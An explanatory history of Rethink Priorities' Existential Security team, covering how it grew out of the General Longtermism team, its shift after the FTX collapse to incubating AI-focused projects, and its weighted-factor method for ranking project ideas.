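# Rethink Priorities' Existential Security team: how it formed, what it set out to do and how it chose its work

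## From the General Longtermism team to the Existential Security team

The Existential Security team was a small group at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement. Members of that movement try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and labour do the most good. In 2023 the team set out to launch new projects to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Existential security is a condition in which that risk is low and stays low. The team had already existed for more than a year as the General Longtermism team, named after longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Nearly all public information about the team comes from its members' posts and funding applications.

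### Rethink Priorities and its two longtermist teams

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018, according to its five-year review. They started with $12,500 of their own money and gave the experiment six months. By late 2022 it had 58 permanent staff and expected to spend about $7.5 million that year, according to its annual report by Kieran Greig (2022). Animal welfare and longtermism each took 36% of its research time, global health and development 17%, and surveys and studies of the effective altruism movement 10%.

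For most of its history, Rethink Priorities tried to help grantmakers and charities make better decisions. By 2022, Greig writes, its leaders had concluded that a lack of research was often not the main obstacle. For some of the most promising opportunities, no organisation existed that could use the available money. Rethink Priorities had operations staff and a record of raising funds, so it began to look for projects to start or support.

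Rethink Priorities' Longtermism department grew from three people at the start of 2022 to 19 in November, counting temporary fellows and contractors. Twelve were on the AI Governance and Strategy team, which studied how governments and companies should manage the risks of advanced AI. The other seven were on the General Longtermism team, led by researcher Linch Zhang.

Zhang also pressed for a Special Projects team, which Rethink Priorities set up inside its operations department in July 2022. The team handles hiring, budgets, contracts and similar work for new projects. It also offers fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. In his review of 2022 for Rethink Priorities, Zhang writes that his main contribution was saying that such a team should exist, and he credits others with its design.

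### The search for megaprojects

The General Longtermism team began work in early 2022, aiming to speed up the creation of "longtermist megaprojects", by which it meant projects that could reduce existential risk at scale by spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The staff would imagine what such projects might have achieved in five to twenty years' time, then work backwards to what someone could do now, such as making a grant, doing a piece of research or starting a small organisation with room to grow.

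Megaprojects appealed partly because they could spend a lot of money. A mid-2022 update by Rachel Norman and Janique Behman of Rethink Priorities (2022) presents them as a way to use the "EA capital overhang", the money that effective altruist donors had available but had not yet found good uses for. When money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, a project that can usefully spend $200 million may deserve more of a researcher's time than one that does slightly more good per dollar but can use no more than $200,000.

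Zhang's main method was "project-first", which meant choosing an idea and then seeking someone to run it. The team would pick ideas that looked good assuming an ideal founder, study their feasibility until five to ten remained, and then recruit founders. In a secondary method, "founder-first", the team would start with a capable person and look for an idea to suit them. The team also planned to find organisations others had already started and help them with operations.

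Two of Zhang's own searches had mixed results. He had long favoured building shelters where people could survive some kinds of global catastrophe, and in 2022 he looked for someone to lead a project to build them. He recommended a grant to Tereza Fildrova, an architect in training who helped to organise a weekend meeting on the subject, and another to an engineer who wanted to test his fit for the work. By December he had found nobody he considered an excellent choice to lead the full project, and he wrote that progress had been noticeably slower than he had hoped. The other search went better. In March he published a proposal for a forecasting centre that would give early warning of pivotal events, and a reader with experience in epidemiology and threat intelligence, whom Zhang calls Alex D, responded with enthusiasm. The two met weekly for some months to plan an organisation with the working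 name Farpoint, which was still looking for money at the end of the year.

Between 1 January and 30 November 2022, the team used about 54.5 full-time-equivalent (FTE) months of research labour, equal to about five people working full time. This slightly overstates the work of the team's own researchers because it includes some of the time of Rethink Priorities' executives. The team spent about $721,000, or roughly $13,000 per FTE-month. Of this total, $542,000 went on direct costs, mostly pay, and $179,000 on a share of the organisation's operations.

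### A drift towards smaller projects

Well before the end of 2022, the team had stopped looking mainly for megaprojects. Zhang describes its real focus that year as "somewhat scalable" entrepreneurial projects and says the shift came before the fall in funding and was independent of it. Small projects that looked cost-effective were much easier to find than large ones, and some staff preferred working on them. People outside the team had also objected to the "megaproject" label.

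His colleagues give the same account. Marie Davidsen Buhl, then the team's research assistant, writes in Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects* that megaprojects were the stated aim but that the team in practice favoured ideas that were much cheaper to pilot. Greig reports that the best ideas found so far needed millions of dollars, rather than the hundreds of millions originally assumed.

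All of these accounts date from after the crash, when it was convenient to say that the team had already been moving away from megaprojects. But the team's activities earlier in 2022 support these accounts. The largest commitments of two of its senior members that year were modest in scale.

Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer on the team, spent most of his time on Condor Camp, which he co-founded to find talented students in Brazil and interest them in longtermist causes. Its pilot, held mid-year in Cusco, Peru, was a ten-day workshop for 13 university students. Three months later, by Greig's count, at least seven of them had gone on to do something the organisers considered valuable, such as founding the first effective altruism university group in Brazil. The count comes from the organisation that ran the camp, and the students were already high achievers, many of whom might have found demanding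 things to do anyway.

Ben Snodin, the team's senior researcher, spent most of April to September on EA Pathfinder, a career service he founded with Claire Boine. It offered advice, coaching and mentorship to professionals with at least five years' experience who wanted to move into work that effective altruists consider important. By December it had served or was serving 110 people. Snodin had by then stepped back for personal reasons. The service continued under Boine and was later renamed Successif.

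After about a year, Carmen Medina replaced Condor Camp's founder, Araujo, as director, as she recounts in a testimonial on the team's web page, Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in the movement, supported the camp in June 2023 and later recommended a further $652,465, according to the grant page at Good Ventures.

Rethink Priorities was slower to change its official language. When Rachel Norman announced its Special Projects programme in the summer of 2022, she still named longtermist megaprojects as the applications the programme most wanted.

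### The fall in funding

Two events then removed most of the case for very expensive projects. Technology shares fell through 2022, which reduced the wealth of some of the movement's donors. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had become one of the largest donors to longtermist work, mainly through a grantmaking body, the FTX Future Fund.

Zhang estimated that the two events together had cut the funds available to effective altruism to a quarter of what they were at the start of the year. He said he had not evaluated this rigorously, and he offered no model or figures from large funders to support it. The argument against megaprojects does not depend on the exact number. When there is less money, a proposal has to do more good per dollar to get funded. Projects that cost a few hundred thousand dollars may still meet that standard, but megaprojects needing hundreds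 of millions a year would take up so much of the remaining money that Zhang thought only a few of the most robust or most valuable could justify the cost. Research into megaprojects also lost much of its value, because its purpose was to prepare projects that somebody would then fund.

By December his view of shelters had changed. He still thought preparatory research was useful, but he no longer thought full construction was worth funding for longtermist donors at the time, partly because of the loss of money and partly because he had come to expect advanced AI relatively soon. That expectation would have counted against an expensive, slow building project even if more money had been available.

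Greig writes that Rethink Priorities had set up the General Longtermism team "in large part to work with the FTX Future Fund". Zhang was also one of the fund's regranters, people it trusted to recommend grants on its behalf, and had recommended 16 grants to ten people and groups. After the collapse he considered the moral and legal status of those grants very uncertain and spent time trying to help the recipients.

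The team had enough money from sources other than FTX to pay its staff until the end of 2023. But FTX's collapse had removed the partner the team was built to work with and much of the reason for its stated aim, and the team had about a year to find a new aim. Zhang thought at the time that it might continue with new projects or merge into the AI Governance and Strategy team.

### The people

Eight people worked on the team in 2022, and five of them were still there after it was renamed. The dates and first roles below come from Zhang's review, and the later positions come from the team's web page and a funding application by Rethink Priorities (2023).

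| Person | Joined the team | First role | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linch Zhang | January 2022 | Research manager, leading the team | Senior researcher with a separate agenda |
| Ben Snodin | February 2022 | Senior researcher | Research manager, leading the team |
| Renan Araujo | February 2022 | Researcher | Research manager |
| Max Räuker | February 2022 | Research fellow | AI governance work, after leaving in May 2022 |
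| Marie Davidsen Buhl | August 2022 | Research assistant | Research analyst |
| Jam Kraprayoon | September 2022 | Research fellow | Research analyst |
| Joe O'Brien | September 2022 | Research fellow | Research assistant, AI Governance and Strategy team |
| Emma Williamson | September 2022 | Research fellow | Not on the team's staff page |

They were generalists, and few had started out studying existential risk. Zhang had written software for Google and Impossible Foods, and had worked on forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic. He joined Rethink Priorities in October 2020, before the team existed. Snodin held a doctorate in theoretical chemistry from Oxford and had been a quantitative analyst in finance, then a senior research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His first task on the team was to finish work on the risks of advanced nanotechnology that he had begun at the institute.

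Araujo has a law degree from the Federal University of Pernambuco and a master's in criminal justice policy from the London School of Economics, and he had led a volunteer group for criminal justice reform in Brazil. He came to the team from the Legal Priorities Project, a group that studies how law can protect the long-term future. He writes in his forum biography that he looked into how constitutions protect future generations, what research space governance needs, and whether extortion law could help reduce risks of vast future suffering while he was there.

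Buhl had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, where she helped run the local effective altruism group, and had held a longtermism fellowship at Rethink Priorities in 2021. Within months of joining the team, she was leading the final version of its model for ranking projects. She also investigated ways to support independent researchers. Kraprayoon had degrees in politics and government and had worked on public sector reform at the Asian Productivity Organization, an intergovernmental body. As a fellow, he studied whether ultraviolet light could disinfect indoor air widely enough to reduce the risk from pandemics, and worked with the campaign group 1Day Sooner on a report about it.

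Two of the fellows moved to AI governance. Räuker worked with Araujo on an early version of the model for ranking megaprojects, and in April 2022 he studied how people enter AI safety research. The study gave him two ideas for recruiting more researchers, but nobody piloted either. He then worked for the AI Governance and Strategy team on a survey about goals for AI policy. O'Brien joined the same team after his fellowship. The funding application cites the later careers of Räuker, O'Brien and Kraprayoon as evidence that a fellowship leads to further jobs. It does not list Williamson, whose next post is unclear.

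### A new leader and a new name

Zhang was still in charge in December 2022, when he published his review and expected to make the final decision on the team's strategy. Snodin wrote most of the resulting plan and published it on 8 May 2023 as a strategy post for Rethink Priorities (2023). By then, Zhang was no longer managing the team.

When a reader asked in the comments why he had gone back to research, Zhang replied that he had never really wanted to be a manager. He had taken the job because he thought the movement was short of managers and because he believed in what the new team could achieve, and he still held both opinions. But he did not think he was unusually well suited to management, and it had not made him happy. Health problems and other personal matters had recently left him less time for it, so he and his colleagues decided that the team would do better if he took on work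 with lighter and less regular demands. He did not step down because of any disagreement over the new strategy. He remained on the staff and pursued his own agenda in strategic clarity research, which addresses high-level questions about what people working to reduce existential risk should aim for.

Snodin also announced the team's new name in his post. He wrote that the team had been called the General Longtermism team "until very recently", and that "Existential Security team" was slightly more descriptive and closer to its focus on reducing existential risk. The old name gave little idea of what the team did, since "General" mainly distinguished it from the AI governance team in the same department.

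The Existential Security team was a continuation of the General Longtermism team under a new name. Snodin dates the team's creation to early 2022 under Zhang and counts that year's work as the team's. An organisation chart in Rethink Priorities' five-year retrospective labels it the "Existential Security Team (formerly General Longtermism Team)". Its remit also stayed broad. Unlike most of Rethink Priorities, the team could aim at results other than research papers.

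The team was now less ambitious, however. Snodin described the team of 2022 as "maximally ambitious" and very keen to grow, and he expected slower growth in 2023. His plan replaced megaprojects with support for new longtermist projects of any size, and left smaller shares of time for strategic research and unforeseen opportunities. Snodin, Buhl and Kraprayoon began to carry out the plan in the spring. Araujo was busy with other work until mid-May, when he joined them.

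## How the team defined its mission and chose its focus areas

### Two options at the end of 2022

When the FTX Future Fund closed, Rethink Priorities had a plan for its AI governance work but not for the rest of its Longtermism department. In Rethink Priorities' annual report, published on 25 November 2022, Greig writes that the organisation was still asking outside stakeholders what the non-AI staff should do next.

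In his review for Rethink Priorities, Zhang writes that by December he was weighing new entrepreneurial projects against merging his team into the AI Governance and Strategy team, where his staff would study how to make an AI catastrophe less likely. He also thought the FTX collapse might have revealed weaknesses in the effective altruism movement that needed research. A revised search for megaprojects was possible but unlikely.

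The team took about three months to decide. In his strategy post for Rethink Priorities, Snodin writes that this was its main work from roughly November to March, although members also continued with their own projects. Entrepreneurship was every member's first choice throughout, even after the fall in funding. He gives four reasons for choosing it:

- It could have a large impact.
- The effective altruism movement had neglected it.
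- Rethink Priorities had a strong operations team, which new projects could use.
- It would make Rethink Priorities' longtermist work more varied, since its other longtermist team already worked on AI governance.

Snodin does not list the alternatives or explain how they compared, so it is unclear how close the team came to merging. The unanimous preference is also weak evidence that the choice was right, because the members had spent much of 2022 on entrepreneurial projects, and Snodin and Araujo had each co-founded one.

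Outside evidence supports the claim of neglect. Rebecca Kagan, Jade Leung and Ben Clifford ran an earlier incubator, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, from April 2020 to May 2021, with money from Open Philanthropy. In their retrospective, they agree that the movement needed more new organisations and was not in a good position to produce them. Their project closed after a year, mainly because its staff moved on, so the gap probably remained in 2023.

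But they also thought the work was very hard. Hundreds of people had expressed interest in starting longtermist projects, but at most about three dozen had experience of both longtermism and entrepreneurship. They were sceptical of any new incubator that tried to cover all of longtermism or whose team lacked experience in the area where it wanted to start projects. They preferred specialised incubators, each run by people with a background in one field. Rethink Priorities was planning a broad incubator staffed by generalists, which was close to what they had warned against. Snodin acknowledged the team's lack of experience and planned to spend a lot of early effort finding expert advisers.

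Snodin divides the work into project research, founder search and founder support. The argument from operations applies mainly to founder support, because an operations team is most useful once there is a project to run. He thought his own team would be best at project research, and he hoped to find partners to help with founders.

### The plan for April to October 2023

Snodin's plan divided the team's time among three focus areas. The team had about 26 months of labour to allocate, with three people working until mid-May and four afterwards.

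Longtermist entrepreneurship, which became the team's incubation work, would take 65% of this, or about 17 months. The programme would range from project research to founder support.

Strategic clarity research would take 25%, mostly in the second half of the year. The team meant to begin with questions about the effective altruism movement, such as what kind of movement its members should want and how cautious they should be about growing it. People at two conferences early in 2023 had encouraged the team to do such research. Snodin thought too few people were doing it, but he worried that a fairly junior team might do it badly. Buhl and Araujo would switch to this work in August, while Snodin and Kraprayoon continued with entrepreneurship.

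The last 10% was flexible time, which members could use for projects they especially cared about or the team could use to respond to urgent events. Snodin cites a precedent from March 2020, when Rethink Priorities temporarily moved about half its research staff to questions about Covid-19. He also thought much of the team's work in 2022, including Condor Camp, could count as this kind of opportunistic project.

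The team set itself four targets:

- five project memos by the end of June, each at least as good as the research speedruns it had published in February, which were shallow investigations of about ten hours each
- one piece of strategic clarity research by the end of October
- one promising new project launched by the end of October
- 11 public research outputs or project ideas by the end of the year, which could include the memos and the strategic research if they contained nothing sensitive

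Three of the four targets were for written work and one was for a launch. This was consistent with Snodin's overall aim for the year, to experiment and learn what kind of work would be most useful after the fall in funding.

### Three experiments

The team planned to try three ways of launching projects, and its June deadline was for the project-first experiment. Mike McCormick was supporting a group of entrepreneurs and executives interested in longtermist projects, and he hoped to bring them together in July or August. The team understood that the group was short of detailed ideas, so it intended to write five plans, present them at the meeting and support anyone who took one up. Snodin also expected the meeting to be useful for finding advisers and possible co-founders. If the meeting did not happen, the team could show the plans to other people.

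Kagan, Leung and Clifford had tried something similar at the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project in spring 2021. They chose 15 ideas, found an adviser for each and contacted 50 possible founders. About a quarter applied, which suggests that entrepreneurs will consider running a project someone else thought of. But only one idea reached the stage where its adviser assessed candidates. For the others, either the adviser lost enthusiasm or the idea needed more development or support than the project could offer. This is a good reason to write detailed plans first, as Snodin's team intended to do.

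Their other findings were less favourable to project-first work. Most of the people they consulted thought the best ideas depended on who was available to carry them out. They also found almost no longtermist ideas that suited conventional start-up founders, who look for a product that can grow quickly and for quick market feedback on whether it works. That was a possible problem for a plan that relied on a group of entrepreneurs.

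The founder-first experiment was smaller and would take only a little of the team's time. Snodin thought the match between founder and project might matter as much as the choice of project, because even an excellent idea can achieve nothing, or do harm, if someone carries it out badly. The drawback was that the team might launch an idea that looked less promising on paper.

In the third experiment, Rethink Priorities would employ one or two "founders in residence" for three to twelve months while they explored ideas and chose one to launch. A salary would make leaving a secure job less risky, and founders would have time to learn about a field and develop a project they felt was their own. They might also advise the team on the other experiments.

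Snodin gives a longer list of disadvantages. The posts might attract good researchers who were poor entrepreneurs. Rethink Priorities would have to pay and support them before any project existed, and would be lending its name to people who were free to pursue their own ideas. A bad hire could also damage the organisation's culture. Shorter contracts or lower pay would reduce these risks, but would also make the posts less attractive to the people the team wanted.

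The team used Manifund, a website where people apply publicly for charitable funding, to seek money for one such position. In its application, Rethink Priorities proposed a 12-month contract and acknowledged that the founder might find no project worth starting, or might start one that later failed. It argued that the trial could still show whether the model was worth using again.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, questioned the model in the comments. He knew of no outstanding technology company that had started this way, and said the start-up programme Y Combinator seemed to have had poor results when it admitted founders without ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, seemed to do well by choosing people first and then giving them ideas. Snodin replied that longtermist projects differ enough from commercial ones to justify a test, and that at least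 one potentially great candidate had expressed interest. If founders do better with an idea supplied by someone else, that is a reason to prefer the team's project research to a year of open-ended exploration, although Chen's examples do not show that the model would fail for charities.

### The revision of 12 June

After a team retreat, Snodin updated the plan on 12 June 2023, five weeks after publishing it. He, Araujo, Buhl and Kraprayoon would now work only on incubation, and in 2023 they would incubate only projects related to AI. They dropped the time set aside for other opportunities and the strategic clarity research planned for later in the year. The team could still change direction, but it would now need a stronger reason to do so. Zhang's separate research continued.

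Snodin said the change was less sudden than it looked. The team had been following the plan since March, so it already had two to three months of experience with it. It was also reacting to outside events, especially signs that some AI projects had become easier to carry out.

The AI Governance and Strategy team had also moved away from strategic research. Michael Aird, who co-led it, wrote in a June 2023 update for Rethink Priorities that there were now many opportunities to influence decisions about AI, and that events were moving fast enough to make some strategic research outdated. His team wanted to spend more time on concrete recommendations.

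### How the mission changed in wording

In the May strategy, Snodin described a team that used "research and other projects" to improve the world from a longtermist perspective. The team had no strong shared opinion about which longtermist priorities mattered most, so it preferred a mix of work that looked good from several longtermist perspectives. In practice, though, it always aimed to reduce some existential risk.

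The June update kept that general description but narrowed the work. Four of the five members now worked only on incubation, and new projects that year were limited to AI.

Rethink Priorities describes the team on its incubation page, which probably dates from July, as launching new organisations and projects "to bolster existential security". The page no longer presents research as a purpose in itself, only as a way of choosing and developing projects. It gives the current focus as extreme risks from advanced AI, "especially through lab governance and US policy". Lab governance means the safety measures and rules that AI companies adopt. Rethink Priorities' five-year review, from July 2023, likewise describes a team concerned with existential risk in general and "currently focused" on AI safety.

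This focus weakened one of the original reasons for choosing entrepreneurship, which was to make Rethink Priorities' longtermist work more varied. Aird's update lists four areas of work for the AI Governance and Strategy team: computing power, China, lab governance and US regulation. The last two are nearly the same as the two areas on the incubation page. Within months of deciding against a merger with that team, the Existential Security team had taken up the same subject. Their methods still differed, since the AI Governance and Strategy team mostly wrote research and recommendations, while the Existential Security team wanted to start organisations.

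### The reasons for choosing AI

Snodin's main reason for narrowing the focus was that most of the ideas the team had found most promising were about AI. On 21 June, nine days after the update, the team published 20 of its favourite ideas in *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, written by Buhl and Kraprayoon. Eleven are specifically about AI, including four of the top five. Another five are about biological risks, and three are about research and grantmaking in the effective altruism movement. The remaining idea, a unit to plan for crises, could apply to either AI or biology.

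But Buhl and Kraprayoon write that the team had judged the ideas on the assumption that AI accounts for a large majority of existential risk, and that the list is "heavily skewed" towards AI as a result. The success of AI projects in this assessment is therefore not independent evidence that the team should work on AI.

The assessment still had some value because the team also considered how feasible each idea was and what harm it might do, so AI ideas could have done badly if they had all been impractical or dangerous. The team could have tested how much the result depended on the assumption by scoring the ideas again with AI making up, say, half of existential risk, but the published list contains no such comparison. The list also leaves out some highly rated ideas that were confidential or especially risky, so outsiders cannot check the balance of the full ranking.

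The assumption came from the average opinion of the team's researchers. If it was correct, it was a good reason to focus on AI even without a ranking. But it is somewhat at odds with the May strategy, in which Snodin had said the team had no strong collective view and wanted work that made sense from several outlooks.

Public attention to AI was a better reason for the change because it did not depend on the team's scoring. Aird writes that public and government concern had grown more than people had expected for 2023, and that effective domestic regulation now seemed more likely. Looking back in December 2023, Snodin attributed the decision to this growth in public awareness and did not mention the ranking. Public attention was a stronger argument for policy projects than for training technical researchers, for example, which may help to explain the later emphasis on labs and US policy.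 It could also bring more people and organisations into the field, leaving fewer gaps for a new project to fill.

The team's small size was a good reason to drop the other two focus areas, since four people could not easily run an ambitious incubator and also study the future of effective altruism. It was also a reason to choose one field for new projects, but that field could have been biosecurity.

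The same is true of the argument that a narrower scope would let the team build expertise and contacts. Kagan, Leung and Clifford had recommended specialised incubators for similar reasons, but they wanted people with a background in the field to run them. Kraprayoon had studied indoor air quality and pandemics, and Zhang had worked on shelters, so the team already had some knowledge of other risks. Snodin acknowledged in December that, compared with others working on existential risk, the team was weaker on AI than on subjects such as civilisational resilience (society's ability to survive and recover from disasters). He still thought focusing on AI had been a good decision.

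## How the team ranked project ideas

In 2022 and again in 2023, the team had hundreds of project ideas and time to study only a few of them properly. It chose between them with a weighted factor model, a scoring table in which people rate each idea on several criteria, multiply each rating by a fixed weight for that criterion and add up the results:

score = sum of (weight × rating)

The weights can determine which idea ranks first, as the invented numbers below illustrate. Ratings run from 0 to 10, and a high safety rating means the project is unlikely to do harm.

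| Invented example | Impact | Tractability | Safety | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Idea B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Idea A would do more good than idea B if it worked, but B is more tractable, meaning easier to carry out. With the first set of weights, A scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8 and beats B. Moving a fifth of the total weight from impact to tractability puts B ahead, even though each project's ratings stay the same.

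Adding up ratings also lets a high rating offset a very low one. With the first set of weights, an idea rated 10 for impact, 5 for safety and 0 for tractability would score 7.0 and beat both A and B, even though nobody could carry it out. The score is therefore safer for deciding what to investigate, which is how the team used it, than for deciding what to launch.

### The 2022 model

In his review for Rethink Priorities, Zhang writes that the model was hard to do well and that the real process was messier than his summary.

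The team collected a few hundred ideas from existing lists, conversations with experts and its own members. It then removed duplicates and ideas that were vague, clearly low in impact or hard to scale up, which left just over 100. Buhl and Araujo, with some help from colleagues, quickly scored these on five criteria: impact at scale, tractability, downside risk, cost and the team's comparative advantage (how well placed it was to help).

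In his strategy post for Rethink Priorities (2023), Snodin writes that the team grouped ideas by their average rank and by how much the ranks varied between scorers. Ideas could qualify for further research because they scored highly or because opinions on them differed widely. This was a sensible use of quick scores. If one person ranks an idea near the top and another near the bottom, one of them may know something the other does not, and a few hours of reading may resolve the disagreement.

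### Thirteen speedruns

The team spent those few hours on research speedruns. It planned 20 and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed. In *Scalable longtermist projects*, which introduces the series, Buhl says each took 10 to 15 hours, slightly more than Zhang's estimate. Junior researchers in their first months on the team did all of them, partly as training, and had no expertise in the subjects. They chose topics by score, but also by personal interest, how much work already existed and how urgently the team needed an answer.

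Buhl planned to publish only three. The others were mainly of internal interest, had grown into larger projects, would have taken too long to prepare or were confidential. The confidential ones included studies of organisations to audit AI companies and to support whistleblowers. She did not choose the three for their promise, so they don't show which ideas the team favoured.

In Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* on food in a nuclear winter, a researcher considered large pilots of foods, such as seaweed, that people could still produce if smoke blocked the sunlight. The researcher estimated that reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points this way would cost about $260 million, which met the team's usual standard of $500 million but not its stricter one of $100 million. The 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, so the true cost could be well below the stricter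 standard or well above the usual one. The researcher relied purely on intuition for one important input, a 15 to 60% chance that pilots would lead governments or philanthropists to have strong food plans in place.

ALLFED, an organisation that studies food supply in disasters, had estimated its own work to be about 100 times as cost-effective. The researcher concluded that somebody should probably run the pilots, but not a new project started by Rethink Priorities, partly because organisations with more expertise were already working on the problem.

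Another speedrun for Rethink Priorities was about a prize contest, offering tens of millions of dollars or more, for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The researcher estimated how much research it would attract by comparing it with the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A reasonably successful contest might draw one-fortieth as much work, or about 175,000 hours. With a $1 billion prize, that would be about $5,700 an hour. After about 16 hours of work, the researcher was "mildly excited", but only about a contest done especially well. The main obstacle was that nobody had a question worth such a prize.

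### The 2023 ranking, step by step

Buhl led the search for new ideas in the spring. In *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?*, Buhl (2023) asked forum readers for entrepreneurial or infrastructure projects. The public replies ranged from a laboratory for building prototype hardware to a television contest in which teams would try to rebuild technology from a manual. The team also asked people privately for ideas.

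In an appendix to the list published that June, Buhl and Kraprayoon describe the process in five steps:

1. The team gathered about 300 ideas, roughly 80% from outside and 20% from its own brainstorming.
2. Three researchers scored the ideas with a weighted factor model, at about two minutes an idea.
3. One or two trusted people from the relevant fields reviewed the top ideas and pointed out any that seemed especially promising or unpromising.
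4. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of the top 30, using the same criteria, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The team discussed some of these ideas with experts again.
5. One researcher left out sensitive projects, put together the public list and proposed a top five, which colleagues reviewed.

The team estimated that the whole process took about 100 hours. Scoring accounts for less than half of that. If three researchers each spent two minutes on each of 300 ideas, that makes 30 hours, and half an hour on each of the top 30 adds 15. With five criteria, two minutes per idea leaves less than 25 seconds for each rating. The team did not itemise the other 55 hours or so, which presumably went on collecting ideas, consulting experts and checking each other's work. The whole process took less time than the 13 speedruns the year before.

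The criteria had also changed. Rethink Priorities' incubation page lists potential impact, cost, downside risk, pilotability (how easily someone could test the idea on a small scale) and neglectedness (how little other people were doing about it). The last two had replaced tractability and comparative advantage. The new criteria suited a team that had less money to draw on and planned to hand its projects to outside founders. The change may have been smaller than it looks, because Buhl wrote in a comment under the list that the researchers had still considered tractability.

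She also said that the team rated each idea's impact by imagining that the project had gone very well, at about the 90th percentile of execution, because they expected most of the benefit to come from a few big successes. The rating was "basically just a guess", and they did not explicitly estimate cost-effectiveness. This method favours ideas that need an exceptional founder, because the team rated them as if they had one.

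### The list of 20

Buhl wrote most of the published list, and Kraprayoon wrote about half the project descriptions. Their tentative top five were:

- **Security at leading AI labs.** A project could direct top security specialists to the labs, making it harder for outsiders to steal powerful models.
- **Coordination between AI labs.** Someone could bring labs together to adopt safety standards, which might ease the competitive pressure to release models too early.
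- **Field building for AI policy.** New programmes could prepare people for government roles, especially in the United States. Buhl and Kraprayoon saw gaps in provision for undergraduates and conservatives.
- **Moves from AI capabilities to AI safety.** Researchers who had worked on making advanced AI more powerful could get help to switch to making it safe. The team knew of no programme specifically for them.
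- **Markets for biodefence technologies.** Market research could find steady buyers for equipment such as far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light disrupts airborne pathogens, so that manufacturers survive until a pandemic comes.

The other AI ideas include a database of AI accidents, engineers for alignment researchers to hire, and training programmes. They also include the alignment prizes from 2022, now worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The biological ideas include a watchdog for unsafe laboratories and a campaign against collecting unknown viruses from the wild. The ideas for the effective altruism movement are to evaluate past grants, check published research and support independent researchers.

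Buhl wrote that about 40% of the original 300 ideas were about AI, 15% about biology, 25% about movement building and 20% about everything else. She attributed the mix mainly to the team's contacts, who supplied more AI ideas. AI and biology each made up a larger share of the final 20 ideas, which included almost none from the "everything else" group.

Buhl and Kraprayoon estimated that they would have about a 40% chance of dropping any given idea after another five to ten hours of work, roughly the rate in the team's 2022 round. At that rate, they would drop eight of the 20 ideas. For four of the ideas, including lab coordination and AI policy, they would encourage only a small number of well-placed people to try.

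The list also became outdated quickly. After leading labs announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, a team member commented that lab coordination had probably become less neglected and less tractable.

When a reader asked for the scores, Buhl replied that the inputs were extremely uncertain and that people might put too much trust in a ranked list from a respected organisation. The concern was reasonable, but without the scores nobody outside the team can check whether different weights would have changed the top five.

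### A developed idea: scenario analysis for AI safety

The crisis planning unit on the list closely resembles a proposal Buhl published for Rethink Priorities on 18 December 2023. She had written it some time earlier as a candidate for incubation, after perhaps 20 hours of research. She suggested a small group that would prepare organisations working on AI risk for sudden changes over the next five years or so, such as a war between the United States and China, a government takeover of AI development, or strong evidence that human-level AI is less than a year away.

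For each scenario, the group would consider how these organisations ought to respond and how they actually would. It would then look for gaps that recurred across scenarios and recommend ways to fill them in advance. It would also run simulation exercises for staff and leaders. Buhl thought such work was undersupplied because it would help the whole field more than any one organisation, so none had enough reason to pay for it.

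She proposed starting with a pilot in which two people would spend a month on a report about one scenario, at a cost of about $16,000 in salaries. They would judge the result by their own impressions and by feedback from the organisations concerned. The pilot would be a cheap way to find out whether anyone wanted the work, though it could not show whether the advice would work in a crisis.

Buhl was only "moderately excited", mainly because running the group well would take someone with strategic judgement, knowledge of AI governance and the trust of people in the field, and such a person could probably do more good in direct policy work. New insights might also be hard to find because so much thinking had already gone into AI strategy, and busy experts and leaders might not take part. The group could also leak sensitive information, give harmful advice or distract people from more important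 work, although she thought most versions of it carried little risk.

She considered several other versions of the project and set them aside:

- Governments might not yet have enough influence over an AI crisis to plan for one, and lobbying them to do so could distract from more important policy requests.
- AI labs would be hard to influence, and other groups were already advising them.
- A forecasting service would need clear warning signs, which are hard to specify.
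- A reserve of people or money for emergencies would need a track record to win trust, and similar projects had struggled to get started.
- Detailed crisis plans would depend on predicting the crisis, and key organisations might ignore them.

She was still quite excited about the government, forecasting and reserve versions. She described the proposal as one that was nearly finished, not as the team's best idea. After the extra hours of work, it had gone from a heading to a plan with a cost estimate, but there was still no one to run it.

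### Doubts about the scoring

The day after Buhl's proposal appeared, Snodin published his personal reflections on the year and wrote that the weighted factor model no longer seemed the best choice. He called this an intuition and gave his reasons in reply to a reader. He recalled that the results differed little from the team's first impressions, and said the scorers had understood little about what each project involved. He had also come to think that people at the centre of work on AI risk know so much about it that their views deserve more weight, even allowing for bias and groupthink. In his view, only someone who knows a field well can tell what it needs and what kind of founder would suit a project.

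He would rather have spent the time learning what those specialists thought and why, or building knowledge and contacts in one area, such as US policy on AI, before considering particular ideas.

It is not surprising that the model's results agreed with first impressions, since the same people supplied the model's inputs. The agreement means the model added little information, but the whole exercise took only the equivalent of two and a half weeks of one person's time. The team lost more time later, when it spent many hours on projects it then decided not to pursue. It seriously considered 19 ideas and took four to founder search.

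Snodin's point about knowledge is harder to answer, because the team consulted specialists only after the first scoring and only about the top ideas. Those specialists had little chance to rescue a good idea that a generalist had scored low in two minutes. Buhl also said the process had not explicitly included asking why nobody was already doing each project. Someone from the field might have known at once if an area was already crowded. Snodin writes that at least once the team found an area much more crowded than its initial research had suggested.

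The decision to work only on AI made the model even less useful. A common set of criteria helps most for comparing unlike things, such as a campaign for cleaner indoor air and a database of AI accidents. About 60% of the 300 ideas were outside the AI category, so most of the scoring had gone to ideas the team was no longer likely to incubate.

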